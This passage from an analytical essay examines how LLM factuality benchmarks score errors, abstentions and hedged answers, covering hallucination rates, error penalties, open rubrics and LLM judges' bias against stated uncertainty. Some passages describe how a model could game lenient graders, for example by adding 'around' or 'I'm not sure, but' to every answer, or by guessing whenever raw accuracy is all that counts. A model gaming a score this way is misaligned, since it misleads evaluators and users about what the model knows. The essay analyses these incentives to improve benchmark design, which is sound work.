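The company also publishes a "hallucination rate":

wrong / (all questions − right).

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. It is easy to misread as selective risk, the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Three of the models from the ten-question example show the difference.

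| Model | Truthful | Raw accuracy | F-score | Omniscience Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60 | 100% |
| Selective | 100% | 50% | 67% | 50 | 0% |
| Silent | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Bold has the worst possible hallucination rate although four in five of its answers are right, because it was wrong on both of the questions it didn't get right. (Selective, for its part, could raise its expected F-score from 67% to about 75% by flipping a coin on the five questions it withheld.)

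In published results, a low hallucination rate did not mean that a reader could trust the answers a model gave. At the benchmark's launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was low because it usually abstained when it lacked the answer. Excluding partly correct answers, about 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 56% of GPT-5's. On a later version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

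A model can raise its hallucination rate by learning more answers. Suppose it gets 40 questions right and 30 wrong and abstains on 30, for a rate of 30/60, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 15 of those 30 and makes the same errors as before, the rate becomes 30/45, or 67%. Something similar seems to explain the results of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported an index of 13 and a raw accuracy 14 points above that of xAI's Grok 4, which scored 39%. Subtracting the index from the accuracy shows that Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on about 40% of all questions, almost the same share as Grok 4. But its hallucination rate was above 80%, compared with 64% for Grok 4, because it had fewer questions left on which it could abstain.

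The rate is therefore most useful for comparing models with similar raw accuracy, where a lower rate means fewer errors. Jackson and colleagues use it this way to compare Claude 4.5 Haiku with gpt-oss-120b.

The hallucination rate works less well as part of a larger average. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's general ranking gives AA-Omniscience's raw accuracy a weight of 10% and its "non-hallucination rate" a weight of 5%. Assuming the second rate is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong and 10 withheld gets 6.80 + 1.56, or 8.36 points, from these two components. If it then answers one of the withheld questions correctly, it gets 6.90 + 1.45, or 8.35. The loss is tiny, but a score for knowledge shouldn't fall when a model replaces "I don't know" with a correct answer. The Omniscience Index, by contrast,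 would rise by a point.

### First on accuracy, behind on errors

Raw accuracy does not distinguish errors from abstentions. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of linked facts, two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each gave replies that matched the facts about the subject 38.8% of the time. Llama's other replies were mostly divided between errors (30.0% of the total) and abstentions, while Gemma rarely abstained and was wrong 58.7% of the time. Despite their equal accuracy, any scoring rule that penalizes errors at all would rank Llama higher.

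When the more accurate of two models also makes more errors, the penalty for errors determines which one ranks higher. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. Grok 4 was also wrong on about 39% of the questions, so it scored barely above zero on the index. GPT-5 was wrong on about 49%, so it scored near −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got only 36% right but was wrong on about 31%, and it ranked first with 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to few hallucinations and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy.

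The pattern recurred in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had set a record for raw accuracy but did worse than other leading models on hallucination. It got 57% of the questions right on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, but its index was 20, so it must have been wrong on about 37%. Gemini 3.1 Pro led the index with 33.

Scores have risen considerably since then. On the latest version of the test, 1.1, Artificial Analysis ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first on the index with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest raw accuracy, 68%, and was wrong on about 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's raw accuracy is at most 68%, so its index score of 54 means it was wrong on at most 14%. The model with the highest raw accuracy still does not lead the index, but both it and the index leader now give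 far more right answers than wrong ones.

### What the FACTS leaderboard puts first

The main score on Google's FACTS leaderboard is a model's average raw accuracy over four tests: answering from memory, answering with a search engine, answering questions about images, and writing long replies based on a supplied document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) lists Gemini 3 Pro first, with 68.8. For the memory and search tests, it also reports accuracy on attempted questions, the F-score, and a "hedging rate", the share of questions a model did not attempt.

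In the memory test, OpenAI's o3 has higher raw accuracy than GPT-5, at 57.0% to 55.7%. But o3 left only 1.9% of the questions unanswered, while GPT-5 left 13.3%. By subtraction, o3 was wrong on about 41% and GPT-5 on about 31%. Per hundred questions, o3 therefore gave 1.3 more right answers and about ten more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if an error matters less than about an eighth as much as a right answer. GPT-5 has the higher F-score, 59.7 against 57.6. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that guessing is the best strategy under raw accuracy. They publish the figures needed to correct for this but don't use them in the main ranking.

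The image test, by contrast, counts a reply as accurate only if it passes two checks. Human annotators list the facts that a good answer must contain, and an automatic judge checks whether the reply covers them and whether it contradicts anything in the list, the image or common knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the coverage check 67.7% of the time and the contradiction check 58.8% of the time, while GPT-5 passed them 59.9% and 64.7% of the time. Their combined scores were similar, at 46.9% and 44.1%, even though GPT-5 left out required facts more often and Gemini made contradictory claims more often.

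Requiring both accuracy and coverage also penalizes small mistakes as heavily as large ones. One reply in the test described a mural correctly on all four essential points but failed because it said the artist's black signature was white. An abstention would have received the same mark, so a model never gains by abstaining under this rule.

### The case against grading on accuracy alone

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that such scoring helps explain why models still confidently state falsehoods. The paper appeared in *Nature* after circulating as a preprint in 2025, and most of its authors have worked at OpenAI.

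The first half of the argument concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the paper's theorem implies that a well-calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases.

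Kalai and colleagues explain that this training may fall short because raw accuracy has no penalty for errors, so a model should always guess, however unsure it is. Even a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right when the question asks for someone's birthday. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors.

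They also tested whether raw accuracy would discourage a developer from fixing the problem. Four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice and withheld the answer if the two replies disagreed. Raw accuracy fell for all four models, while the score with a one-point penalty rose. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, went from 71% right and 28% wrong to 61% right and 9% wrong. A developer who cared only about raw accuracy would reject this method, though many users would want it.

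OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the argument with two of the company's own models on SimpleQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher on raw accuracy but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. With a fixed penalty for each error, it would score higher overall only if that penalty were less than 2/49, or about 0.04, of the credit for a right answer.

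These models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so the table alone doesn't show that guessing put o4-mini ahead. A rerun by Kalai and colleagues gives stronger evidence that it did. With no instructions about scoring, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini got 20.6%. When the prompt said that only correct answers would earn credit and told the model to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, while o4-mini got 20.2%.

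The rerun also suggests that abstaining had been the better choice for GPT-5-mini. It attempted an extra 61.7% of the questions but gained only 5.8 points of raw accuracy, so only about 9.4% of the new answers were correct. Even its F-score fell, from about 23.4% to 22.0%, as the rule above predicts when the success rate of new answers is below half the original F-score, here 11.7%.

These findings show what raw accuracy rewards, but they are weaker evidence of how much leaderboards cause current models to guess, which Kalai and colleagues do not measure. GPT-5-mini abstained on more than half the questions even though nearly all the benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, so developers evidently respond to other pressures too.

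### Stating the price in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", in which the prompt includes the scoring for correct answers, errors and abstentions. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3 and an abstention earns 0, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. The same question can appear with several error penalties, including zero. Kalai and colleagues would add these instructions to the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards, because they expect developers to neglect separate tests for hallucination.

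This scheme includes raw accuracy as the setting with no penalty for errors. Cautious models are no longer at a disadvantage in that setting, because the instructions tell every model to guess. The other settings test whether a model can adjust its caution to the penalty. In the experiments, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception.

The AA-Omniscience prompt states that "I don't know" is better than a wrong answer, but not how much better. A model that abstained whenever it was less than 80% sure would be following the prompt sensibly, but it would score lower than one that happened to set its threshold at 50%.

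Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics differ from ordinary use, since people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A patient asking about warfarin doesn't say that a wrong answer is 99 times as bad as no answer. The model has to infer this, and only a test that leaves the penalty unstated can measure whether it does. Kalai and colleagues also accept that replies such as "I would guess" don't fit any of the three grades, so graders have to force them into one.

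### Objections to penalizing errors

The most obvious objection is that a model that never answers can win. Such a model would have come fourth of 36 on AA-Omniscience at launch and first in Ravikumar's rescoring of SimpleQA. Jackson and colleagues reply that no real model did this, and that even the most reticent one attempted 42% of the questions. They also consider reducing the penalty to half a point, so that a model that answered every question and got half right would score 25 instead of tying at 0 with a model that answered none.

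The penalty should reflect the harm that errors do, so it shouldn't be lowered only to demote the silent model. Ravikumar more convincingly defends the ranking, arguing that the silent model comes first only when no other model clears the threshold, and that first place is then correct. This ranking doesn't show which model knows most, so Ravikumar would also publish the scores at other penalties and each model's abstention rate. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four model replies was wrong, and Jackson and colleagues also selected for difficulty. A model that scores below the silent model on such questions may therefore still be worth consulting on ordinary ones.

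Any particular penalty for errors is arbitrary, but this complaint applies equally to scores that don't mention a penalty. Raw accuracy sets the penalty at zero, and the F-score sets it at a value that depends on the model's own results. Kalai and colleagues say that a one-point penalty is not right for every use, though arguably better than none. A threshold sweep avoids choosing one penalty, but when the ranking of two models depends on the penalty, as it does for o3 and GPT-5 on FACTS, users still have to decide how bad an error is.

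Penalties for wrong answers magnify the effect of errors in the answer key. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, for example because reputable sources disagree or more than one answer is correct. If a model answers every question correctly but 3% of its answers are marked wrong because of a faulty key, it scores 97 out of 100 with no penalty, 94 with a penalty of 1, 70 with a penalty of 9, and −200 with a penalty of 99. Abstaining on every question would score 0. A benchmark with 3% faulty questions therefore cannot test whether a model is reliable enough for a threshold of 99%. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and in 57% of those on virology. He considers clean answer keys a precondition for the reform and points to a corrected version of 5,700 MMLU questions.

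Penalties could also widen gaps between groups of users. Ravikumar gives the example of a model that abstains on medical questions in Swahili because it lacks the knowledge to answer them. The score rightly rewards this, but Swahili speakers get less help than English speakers, and an average over all languages hides the difference. He proposes reporting each language's abstention rate along with its success rate on attempted questions, matched for difficulty. If a model is right on 85% of the questions it attempts in English and 98% of those it attempts in Swahili, it is probably applying a stricter threshold for answering in Swahili and withholding answers people could have used. If the success rates are equal, the extra abstentions more likely reflect a real lack of knowledge. AA-Omniscience cannot provide this comparison because all its questions are in English. Separate F-scores for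 each language would not help either, because the threshold of F/2 would encourage the most guessing in the languages the model knows least.

The last objection is that developers have already used post-training to make models more willing to admit ignorance, without any change to the main benchmarks. Ravikumar considers this the strongest argument against his position, but replies that the improvement is partial. He cites Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that reasoning training made abstention worse, and Yin and colleagues, who found that one training method reduced the use of invented tools only by making the model less useful. He says he would change his mind if training brought errors below 10% on a demanding test of abstention without any reform of scoring.

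The results above support a position between the two. Developers can train a model to abstain on questions it would mostly get wrong, as they did with GPT-5-mini, so progress doesn't require benchmark reform. But GPT-5.5 was still wrong on more than a third of AA-Omniscience's questions in April 2026, even though the prompt asked it to admit when it didn't know. And when training does succeed, scoring by raw accuracy makes the model look worse, as it did when GPT-5-mini ranked below o4-mini.

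## When does a combined score misjudge a model that hedges?

Open rubrics assign scores to a right answer, an error and an "I don't know", but not to a reply such as "probably Fincher", which falls between an answer and an abstention. A grader with only three marks has to call each such reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. How it marks them can move a model from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

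### Four kinds of hedge

Suppose the question is who directed *Fight Club*. "Fincher, 70%" is the most useful hedge if 70% is the model's real confidence, because users can compare it with the certainty they need. Users who read "Probably Fincher" know to check the name before relying on it, but not how urgently. "Fincher or Soderbergh" narrows the answer to two names, which is nearly enough for someone who can look both up. "An American director" is vaguer, so the model can be more confident in it than in any name. It doesn't help someone who wants the name, but it may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the director was British.

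Wei and colleagues give SimpleQA's automatic grader detailed instructions on hedging. Applied to these four replies, the instructions lead to roughly the following marks.

| Reply | If it fits the truth | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| "Fincher, 70%" | correct | incorrect |
| "Probably Fincher" | correct | incorrect |
| "Fincher or Soderbergh" | incorrect | incorrect |
| "An American director" | not attempted | incorrect |

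The grader ignores numbers and qualifying words, gives no credit for a true but vague answer, and marks a list of possible answers incorrect even if it includes the right name. In one example from the instructions, the question is what Barack Obama's children are called. The grader should mark a reply that offers Malia and Sasha as one of three possible pairs incorrect, just as it would a reply that he has no children.

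The instructions handle incomplete answers more sensibly. "Malia" alone is incorrect, but a reply that names Malia and admits to not knowing the other child counts as not attempted. The difference seems fair because only the bare "Malia" could leave a reader thinking that Obama has one child. People also lose marks for bare partial answers. When Wei and colleagues had a person answer 1,000 of the questions as a check, seven of the 41 answers they counted as really wrong were just incomplete, such as a year where the question asked for a month and year.

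### One reply, three marks

Other benchmarks use different rules. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, allows a reply to mention several candidates as long as it settles on the right one, and grades a list with no final choice as not attempted. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) kept the original rule, under which a reply may hedge only if it contains nothing incorrect. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells its grader to accept any answer that "matches, implies or covers" the right one and to ignore linguistic cues, so a list with no final choice could be graded correct. If an error loses one point, "Fincher or Soderbergh" could score −1, 0 or 1, depending on the benchmark.

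Approximate numbers cause a similar problem. If the right answer is 120,000, SimpleQA's grader should mark "100k" incorrect and "around 100k" not attempted. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) instead counts a specific answer as a claim even if it includes "around" or a brief caveat. Its classifier helps select the test questions, so this rule affects which questions a model is tested on.

Cheng and colleagues added a fourth mark, "unknown", to the FACTS memory test for cases where the grader is unsure whether a reply matches the answer key. They found that it made the other marks more accurate. Neither this mark nor, despite its name, their "hedging rate" records a model's own doubt. Ravikumar distinguishes partial answers from abstentions and deliberately leaves partial answers unscored, because his three-way scheme covers only questions with discrete answers.

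### From last place to first

Hedger gives the same ten answers as Bold, each with 80% confidence, and eight are right. Sorter is certain of five answers, all right, and 60% confident in the other five, three of which are right. If errors lose one point, Bold scores 6, Selective 5 and Silent 0. Hedger and Sorter could get any of these scores:

| How the grader treats hedged answers | Hedger | Sorter |
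|---|---|---|
| As ordinary answers | 6 | 6 |
| As abstentions | 0 | 5 |
| Right ones as correct, wrong ones as abstentions | 8 | 8 |
| Right ones as abstentions, wrong ones as errors | −2 | 3 |

Depending on how its ten replies are scored, Hedger can tie with or beat Bold, and can tie with or finish below Silent, which gives no answers. A one-point penalty suits a reader who acts on any answer that is more likely right than wrong. That reader would use all of Hedger's answers, so 6 is the right score for that reader.

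Counting Hedger's answers as ordinary answers stops being right when the penalty for errors rises. At a penalty of 9, readers should act only at 90% confidence, so they would ignore all of Hedger's answers. Counting them as ordinary answers gives 8 − (2 × 9) = −10, while counting them as abstentions gives 0, which is what the readers actually get. The right convention changes at a penalty of 4, where the confidence threshold is 80%. A grader that uses the same convention at every penalty will therefore misscore Hedger either below 4 or above it.

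### Information the score throws away

Hedger's score of 6 is fair to its readers at a one-point penalty, but it doesn't show that Hedger's answers are safer to use than Bold's for anyone more cautious. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting knowledge, shows how useful hedges can be. It grouped answers from a Llama model by how they expressed confidence or doubt. The model was right 70.9% of the time when it wrote "I am confident" or "certainly", 51.2% with "I believe" or "likely", and 30.0% with "not sure" or "possibly". Answers with no such wording were right 61.1% of the time.

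When each error subtracts one point, all 2,458 answers score about 503. The 237 answers marked "not sure" or "possibly" lower that total by about 95, so a reader who skipped them would get about 598. A grader that ignores this wording penalizes the model for about 166 errors that it had marked as uncertain.

Keeping a model's confidence doesn't help if the score uses it linearly, as the V-value does, because a linear score rewards the model for exaggerating its confidence. Calibration figures can also mislead if they cover only the questions that count as attempted. If the grader counts Sorter's five uncertain answers as abstentions, Sorter's Brier score improves from 0.12 to a perfect 0, even though its replies haven't changed.

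Models can also lose points when they haven't been told the scoring rule. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to Fincher being the director and 30% to Soderbergh. Naming both gives the user a 90% chance of seeing the right name, but SimpleQA's instructions count that reply as an error, so with one point off for errors it always scores −1. Naming only Fincher would score 0.2 on average. A model told the rule would therefore drop Soderbergh, which would raise its average score but make its reply less informative. The list's low score reflects how poorly the reply fit the scoring rule as much as what the model knew.

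### Judges that dislike doubt

Graders may not follow their own conventions. Most are now language models, and several experiments suggest that they mark replies down simply for uncertain wording. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a test of this called EMBER. The test used 2,000 replies by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot to factual questions, each of which people had marked right or wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to include a phrase of certainty ("I am confident that") or of doubt ("I'm not sure, but"), and people checked the results. The phrases came from the 20 most common of each kind in model output. Five judge models were given the question, the correct answer and one version of the reply, and were asked to label the reply correct or incorrect.

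The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's correct replies.

| Judge | No added phrase | Certainty added | Doubt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

The weakest Llama judge rejected more than half of the correct replies when they sounded unsure. Larger judges were generally but not always more robust. GPT-4o, one of the strongest judges in the test, still rejected about a quarter. Doubt affected GPT-4o less on the Bing replies, where its acceptance of correct replies fell from 88.9% to 82.3%.

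Hedging can greatly lower a combined score. Of the 1,000 GPT-4 replies, 844 were right, so with one point off for each error the true score is 688. Graded by GPT-4o, the plain replies would score about 621, and the same replies with doubt added would score about 280, a drop of more than half although no fact has changed. As with mistakes in an answer key, the penalty for errors makes the loss larger, because each rejected correct answer lowers the score by two points instead of one.

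Adding phrases of certainty or doubt to the replies barely affected human judges' accuracy. Three groups of three people graded the same 100 replies, with each group seeing a different version. Their accuracy was 87.3% without added phrases, 87.3% with phrases of certainty and 87.0% with phrases of doubt.

EMBER probably overstates the problem somewhat. Its phrases of doubt include "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which sounds like a refusal, and the judges could not mark such a response "not attempted". Some rejections may therefore reflect a strict view of what counts as an answer. That can't explain all of them, since the human judges read the same kinds of phrase and still graded the content.

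The judges also compared pairs of outputs, one right and one wrong, over 823 instructions. When only the right output sounded unsure, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 93.3% to 88.3%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, which is below chance. In a comparison closer to a real leaderboard, Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's outputs to GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after phrases expressing doubt were added to GPT-4o's outputs. This reversal is harder to call a mistake, because needless doubt about something simple does make a reply worse. But it would also penalize a developer whose model hedged honestly.

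### Newer judges, and judges without an answer key

The bias has also turned up in systems newer than EMBER's judges. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, which score replies so that developers can train other models on the scores. The paper argues that a reward model capable of the task should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last.

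One experiment put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. All five models tested preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Their accuracy at picking right answers over wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average when only the right answer was hedged.

Stating uncertainty as a number doesn't necessarily avoid the bias against hedging. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models score an otherwise identical reply higher when it states higher confidence. Similarly, in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models screening job candidates gave hedged answers an average score of 2.610 and confident ones 3.276, and every model tested favoured the confident answers.

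A reward model's lower scores for hedged answers are partly justified, because the model has no answer key and expressed doubt is weak evidence of error. But EMBER's judges had the answer key when they graded the factual replies, so hedging should not have affected their grades.

Fein and colleagues also found a partial fix. They computed the average difference in a reward model's internal activity between hedged and direct versions of the same answers, then removed that component before scoring. This reduced the bias in all five models without a significant loss of accuracy on a general test. The models now scored the direct version higher when they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and the hedged version higher when they had ranked them wrongly. The method requires access to the reward model's internals, which most people who grade with a commercial model don't have.

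Changing the prompt is easier but less effective. Some prompts in the EMBER study made judges more robust, but none solved the problem. Using several judges won't help much if they share the bias. Averaging their scores also cannot remove another shared fault, the low scores that judges give to correct answers missing from their answer key (*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, 2026).

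### What does a model mean by "probably"?

The case for crediting hedges depends on whether they indicate that an answer is more likely to be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) studied hedges that models used without being asked to, and found them to be a weak sign of error. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but about three-quarters of wrong answers had no hedge.

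The study also sorted answers into three levels of certainty, which separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some questions left out what they referred to, which was an obvious reason for doubt, but only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to them stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

The Llama figures in *Don't Pick a Winner* look better because accuracy fell steadily as stated certainty fell. A Qwen model in the same study had an even wider spread in accuracy, from 79.9% for "I am confident" to 28.3% for "not sure". But 67% of Qwen's answers contained no hedging or confidence word, and only 58.7% of those were right, so a grader that treated this model's plain wording as 100% confidence would be badly wrong.

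Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked whether a model uses phrases such as "perhaps" consistently, even if it uses them differently from people. If so, a grader could learn how much confidence each phrase indicates for that model. For each of 13 models, on 11 sets of questions, they collected the sentences in which the model used a given phrase. For each sentence, they sampled further replies to the same question and calculated the share that did not contradict the sentence. They called the average of those shares the phrase's "marker internal confidence".

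The dictionaries worked fairly well within one set of questions but worse across sets. For GPT-5, the value learned for a phrase differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by an average of 0.11 in the same set and 0.26 in a different one. The phrases also had similar values, even though the models' confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of the values within a set was only about 8% of their average.

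Most models ranked the phrases in much the same order from one set to another, but largely because of the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Larger models within a family used phrases more consistently but distinguished less between them.

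These results measure confidence by agreement between samples, so they share that measure's weaknesses. Still, a grader can probably rely more on whether an answer is hedged than on whether it says "likely" or "possibly". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that Eikema and colleagues also found that models use hedging words inconsistently, and that they improved the match between words and confidence by fine-tuning.

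A badly placed hedge may also harm users by leading them to reject a correct answer. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept an AI partner's contributions, some of which carried hedges based on the system's own uncertainty. Of the contributions the system flagged, 69% were wrong. Acceptance of flagged contributions that were correct fell from 87% to 49%, while acceptance of flagged errors fell only from 57% to 41%. The numbers were small and the overall differences were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence against giving credit for every hedge.

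### Answers at several levels of detail

A model can hedge without a hedging word by giving a vaguer answer, which may be the most natural way to express partial knowledge. Asked when the economist Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958 on different attempts. All three dates are wrong, but the year is right. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) uses this example to argue that models often know more than their wrong answers suggest.

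Their method, GRANOLA, gives each question an ordered list of correct answers. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. A reply counts as accurate if it matches any level. Its informativeness is

exp(−λ(*i* − 1)),

where *i* is the level it matches, counted from the most specific, and λ sets how fast credit falls. With λ = 0.69, the three levels are worth about 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Wrong answers and "I don't know" get zero for informativeness, and accuracy leaves out the "I don't know" replies.

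Yona and colleagues built lists of answers for 12,452 questions by giving a language model short descriptions from Wikidata, a public database. They checked the answers to 124 questions by hand and found none that were false, though 6% were trivial and 9% were no vaguer than the one before. They then tested two versions of Google's PaLM 2 with a technique that samples several replies and asks a model to state what they have in common, which for the three birth dates would be "1958".

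Accepting vaguer answers raised measured accuracy by only about 5 points with ordinary answering, because the models nearly always gave specific answers, but by close to 20 points with the new technique. In the smaller model, the technique cut errors from 50% to between 35% and 37%, about the same as instructions to say "I don't know". But the model abstained on 7% of questions, compared with up to 20% under those instructions, and gave vaguer correct answers to 20%, compared with about 5%. Accuracy under ordinary grading fell steeply for obscure people and places, while accuracy under GRANOLA levelled off.

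An automatic measure of similarity to the answer key would barely separate correct but vaguer answers from wrong ones. On one such measure, BLEURT, exact answers averaged 0.83, correct but vaguer answers 0.28, and wrong answers 0.26.

### When vagueness earns too much

Accepting vaguer answers creates the opposite problem because they are easier to guess. Yona and colleagues point out that a model can answer "Russia" for the birthplace of someone with a Russian-sounding name without knowing anything about the person. GRANOLA accuracy gives that guess the same credit as naming the right city, so it overstates knowledge, most of all for obscure people, where the gap between the two ways of grading was widest. Informativeness gives the guess less credit but doesn't penalize it when it is wrong, so a model can maximize its score by always guessing something.

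A penalty for errors reduces the incentive. If a vague answer is worth *w* when right and loses *k* when wrong, it beats silence only when its probability of being right is above

*k*/(*w* + *k*).

With a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, vaguer answers have to be more reliable to be worth giving. The probability of being right must exceed 1/2 for a fully specific answer, 2/3 for one worth half a point and 0.8 for one worth a quarter. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of getting Bils's full birth date right and a 90% chance of getting the year right, and the year is worth half a point. The date scores −0.6 on average and the year 0.35, so the year is the best reply. The scheme still doesn't distinguish knowledge from an easy guess. If a surname alone makes a country 90% likely, guessing that country also earns credit, unless the grader subtracts what a model could score from the name alone.

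Lists can hide ignorance in the same way. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) describes a system that returns a list when it can't narrow the answers to one. It uses several fine-tuned variants of a model, each of which assigns its own probability to each answer. The system drops an answer if its highest probability is below another answer's lowest. If the variants give Fincher between 50% and 70% and Soderbergh between 20% and 40%, the system returns only Fincher. If Soderbergh's range is 30% to 55%, it returns both names.

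On multiple-choice questions, the system gave a single answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. Its answer sets contained the right option on 89% to 98% of questions, though they averaged only 1.1 to 1.5 options. A grader that credits any list containing the right answer, with no penalty for length, would reward the longest list a model could write.

Some hedges never lower a model's score. Under SimpleQA's instructions, putting "around" before a wrong number can change its grade from incorrect to not attempted. The instructions don't cover "around 120k" when the answer is 120k. If the grader accepts it, a model should put "around" before every number. Likewise, if a grader doesn't penalize wrong answers that begin "I'm not sure, but", Bold could add those words to all ten of its answers and raise its score from 6 to 8. Readers couldn't use the warning to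 tell which answers to doubt, because it would be on every answer. Current models may or may not exploit such rules, but training on them would reward these hedges.

Judges are sometimes more lenient with wrong replies that sound unsure, even without being told to be. In EMBER, GPT-4-turbo rejected 91.7% of GPT-4's wrong replies when they were plain and 88.5% when they sounded unsure. The effect is small, and the other four judges were stricter when wrong replies sounded unsure.

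### What would a fairer score cost?

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Wei and colleagues did this in a separate experiment with SimpleQA, where models gave a best guess and a confidence score in separate fields. A judge can then grade the guess without seeing the confidence score, and a proper scoring rule can combine the grade with the stated confidence. The models consistently overstated their confidence, which such a rule should penalize. But people rarely ask for percentages, so a model could do well on this test and still sound certain of everything in conversation.

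Graders can instead translate ordinary wording into numbers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) had a Llama 4 model read each sentence and estimate how likely the hedging words made the claim seem. The estimates ranked phrases sensibly, with "almost certain" well above "unlikely". They describe how a reader would interpret the words, which may not match the answering model's own confidence. The reader's interpretation seems the right one for grading, since readers act on it. But the translation requires a second automatic judge besides the one that checks the facts, and it adds its own errors.

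A cruder version uses three levels: silence, a hedged answer and a plain answer. If a hedge counts as 50% confidence, one point for correctness minus the Brier penalty gives a hedged answer 0.75 when right and −0.25 when wrong, while a plain answer gets 1 or −1 and silence gets 0. A model then scores best by staying silent below 25% confidence, hedging between 25% and 75%, and answering plainly above that. Sorter scores 6.75, Bold 6 and Selective 5. Hedger gets 5.5 if it says "probably" every time, because a plain answer scores better at 80%. Adding "I'm not sure" to every answer now lowers Bold's score to 5.5 instead of raising it to 8. This version is less precise, since the same word covers 30% and 70%, and the model has to know how each kind of answer is scored.

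For lists, the model can attach a probability to each name. Paying it the probability it gave the right name would bring back the V-value's reward for exaggeration. A better score is

2*q* − Σ*qⱼ*²,

where *q* is the probability given to the right answer (zero if the list doesn't include it) and the sum runs over every name on the list. With a single name, this is one point for correctness minus the Brier penalty. Honest probabilities do best, and they earn Σ*pⱼ*² on average, where *pⱼ* is the chance that each name is right. "Fincher 60%, Soderbergh 30%" averages 0.45, compared with 0.36 for "Fincher 60%" alone, so the second name is worth including. A list of 100 directors at 1% each averages only 0.01, so long lists of guesses earn almost nothing. The formula works only if no two answers on the list can both be right, which rules out mixing "Fincher" with "an American director", and few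 people would want to read replies in this form.

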